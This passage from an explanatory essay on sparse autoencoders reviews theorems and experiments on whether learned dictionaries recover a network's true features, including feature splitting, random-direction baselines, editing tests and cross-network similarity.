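Peng and colleagues emphasise that the theorem does not show that such features exist. They say its conclusion is so strong that one could take it as a reason to doubt the assumptions. The third assumption is the least realistic, because no collection of texts could contain every combination of 50 features out of a million. Some combinations, such as "dog" without "animal", don't occur at all. Real autoencoders also don't describe activations exactly.

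Their second theorem is closer to practice because it covers dictionaries that are too small and only approximate. Let p_i be the probability that feature i is active, and T(m) the sum of these probabilities for all features beyond the m most common. A dictionary of size m recovers feature i if

p_i ≥ C T(m),

where C is a constant. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common features and add rarer ones. This theorem assumes that k is right, that every feature sometimes occurs without any given other, and that the dictionary's error is within a fixed factor of the lowest possible.

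The guarantee is weak. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i², a dictionary 100 times as large is guaranteed to recover only about 10 times as many features. In simulations, dictionaries recovered far more than the theorem guarantees. A third theorem extends the result to families of features such as "animal" and "dog", but it guarantees only that the entries are active on the right inputs, not that their directions are exact.

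### Testing whether features persist

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers. They trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries and counted two entries as a match if their directions had a dot product of at least 0.7. In the 4,096-entry dictionaries, 72.6% of entries for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match in every larger dictionary. Chance cannot explain this, because random directions in these spaces typically have a dot product of less than 0.02.

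Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For comparison, principal components, which depend heavily on the data, shared at most 15% and usually about 1%. More common features were more likely to match, as the theory predicts.

This is good evidence that autoencoders find something stable, at least in embedding models, but weaker evidence for a definite list of features. At least 41% of the directions had no match when the training texts changed, and a defender of the theory could explain almost any such failure by saying that the unmatched features were too rare. Peng and colleagues also cite work by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose showing that autoencoders learn different features even when they differ only in their random starting values. The theory allows for this among rare features, but a common feature that appeared in one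 run and not in another would count against it.

### Features that split and return

As a dictionary grows, a broad entry often splits into narrower ones. In a simple example from the embedding models, one entry responds to inputs that begin with the letter "a". For each two-letter beginning, the table gives the share of inputs on which this entry was active.

| Entries in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
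| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, the "a" entry failed to activate on most inputs beginning with "ab", "ap" or "as". Each of these letter pairs had its own entry, whose direction combined the feature for that pair with some of the general "a" feature. This makes the description sparser, because an "ab" input needs one blended entry instead of two separate ones. Anyone who used the "a" entry to detect words beginning with "a" would miss many of them, and checking only the inputs that activate the entry would not reveal the error.

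In the largest dictionary, the general entry returned, as the theory predicts for a dictionary with enough room, but the researchers had also raised the number of active entries from 32 to 128. When they allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active entries as the largest, the effect disappeared. Most of the splitting may therefore come from too strict a limit on k rather than from the dictionary's size.

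Blended entries could also explain some of the large overlaps between dictionary directions. Two entries that both contain part of the "a" direction will point in similar directions even if the underlying features are perpendicular. The median overlap among the entries for inputs beginning with "a" fell from 0.144 in a dictionary of about 33,000 entries to 0.008 in the largest. If this holds more widely, part of the measured clustering comes from the autoencoders rather than the models. So far the evidence comes from one family of features in one model.

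### Dictionaries with random parts

Researchers who generate artificial data know which items it contains. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 known features with random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder on these activations, using the correct dictionary size and the correct k.

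When all features were equally common, three of the four kinds explained roughly 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, came close to only 3 of the 3,200 directions. TopK found 99.9% of the features. When some features were much more common than others, all four kinds explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones.

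This was a severe test because, by the estimate 2k ln(M/k), reading 20 active features out of 3,200 takes about 200 dimensions, twice as many as the data had. Even sparse optimisation with the correct dictionary would probably fail on many inputs. TopK's success therefore suggests that a large sample can reveal the directions even if no decoder can read most of the individual inputs. The autoencoders that failed were far from the lowest possible error, so they do not contradict the theorem of Peng and colleagues. They show that ordinary training can explain most of the variance and still stop far short of the dictionary the theorem describes.

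Korznikov and colleagues had no list of features for real activations, so they compared ordinary autoencoders with ones whose training they restricted. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B, using dictionaries of 73,728 entries. Under the mildest restriction, each direction had to keep a dot product of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These autoencoders explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the ordinary ones.

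The mild version also did well when a language model wrote a short description of each entry and then used it to guess which texts would activate that entry. The model guessed correctly 88% of the time, compared with 90% for ordinary dictionaries and the 50% expected by chance.

The mild version can learn a great deal about the features while staying within the 0.8 limit. A direction can be 0.8 times its random starting vector plus 0.6 times a true feature direction, which gives it an overlap of 0.6 with the feature. Among 73,728 purely random directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions, the closest to any given feature would typically have an overlap of about 0.1.

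The stricter versions are more informative. One kept the directions completely random. The other kept the readings random, so training could change only the thresholds and the output directions.

| Test | Ordinary training | Random directions | Random readings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Detecting a concept from one entry | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
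| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

In the second row, researchers choose the single dictionary entry that best separates two groups, such as positive and negative reviews. Guessing scores 0.50. Random directions did as well as learned ones. With tens of thousands of entries to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance, so a high score is weak evidence that the dictionary is right.

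The version with random readings is close to a mushroom body. Its units have random inputs, only the strongest stay active, and most of the learning happens at the output. It detects concepts fairly well, which is less surprising given the fly simulations, where any 150 random units were enough to learn arbitrary labels. A good score on such a test shows that a set of units is useful for learning, and a random expansion already meets that standard. On the test of written descriptions, only about 30% of its entries scored above 0.7.

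Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests and not a verdict on sparse autoencoders, and this seems right. The clear gaps in the first and third rows show that the dictionary captures something about the model through training, but the near-ties show that several popular tests cannot measure how much.

### Whether the model uses the features

Shi and colleagues point out that a feature can be easy to describe and still play no part in the network's computation. To show that the network uses a feature, researchers have to change it and measure how the network's behaviour changes.

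The editing test in the table does this. Given the statement "Paris is in France", the researchers replace some of the dictionary strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, so the 0.57 to 0.62 for random directions is only about 0.07 to 0.12 better than no edit. Ordinary dictionaries scored clearly higher, so some of what they learn does affect the model's answers. But the mild version, with directions near their random start, did at least as well and reached 0.78 at one setting, so a high score does not require exactly the right directions.

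When Templeton and colleagues held Claude 3 Sonnet's entry for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its usual maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This shows that the entry's direction influences what the model writes about, but not that it is a single feature, because a blend of "bridge" and "San Francisco" might have much the same effect.

The swapped codewords in the 100-function network are clearer evidence, because the researchers chose the inputs and so knew the features in advance. The interventions on language models support only the conclusion that some recovered directions affect the model's behaviour. They don't show whether each direction represents one item, part of an item or several items.

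### Channels without fixed axes

Researchers who study smell also know what the channels are, and can record from a single glomerulus or block its receptor. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that no set of axes is built in as special. It can be rotated, along with the weights that use it, without changing the network's output.

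The number of channels that a feature switches on (w) has no fixed meaning in the residual stream, because a feature that uses a single dimension before a rotation may use all of them afterwards. Rotation does not change the dot products between directions, so measures of interference still make sense. A list of "active channels" does not make sense in the residual stream, though it does for the neurons inside a feed-forward layer.

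An autoencoder can work without fixed axes, because rotating the activations rotates the best dictionary with them. Comparing two networks is harder, because they can represent the same features in entirely different directions. By contrast, the same odorant gives two mice similar codewords, since they have the same receptor types.

In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) calculate how different two networks with the same features can look under a standard comparison. The comparison checks whether inputs with similar representations in one network also have similar representations in the other. If both networks represent the same M features in N dimensions, with unrelated random directions, the similarity score is only about N/M when M is much larger than N. With 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, it would be about 3%, although the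 features are identical. Two networks that share only some of their features can score higher than two that share all of them, if the second pair represents its features in fewer dimensions.

In simulations, the team then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations without giving them the true features. Comparing the features the autoencoders recovered restored part of the missing similarity. Features recovered from existing vision and language models also matched better than the raw activations did. Similarly, Peng and colleagues found about 11,000 entries with closely matching activity in the largest dictionaries for their two embedding models. That is only about 8% of each dictionary, but the models came from different developers and their activations have different numbers of dimensions, so these entries are among the best candidates for features that do not depend on one network or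 training run.
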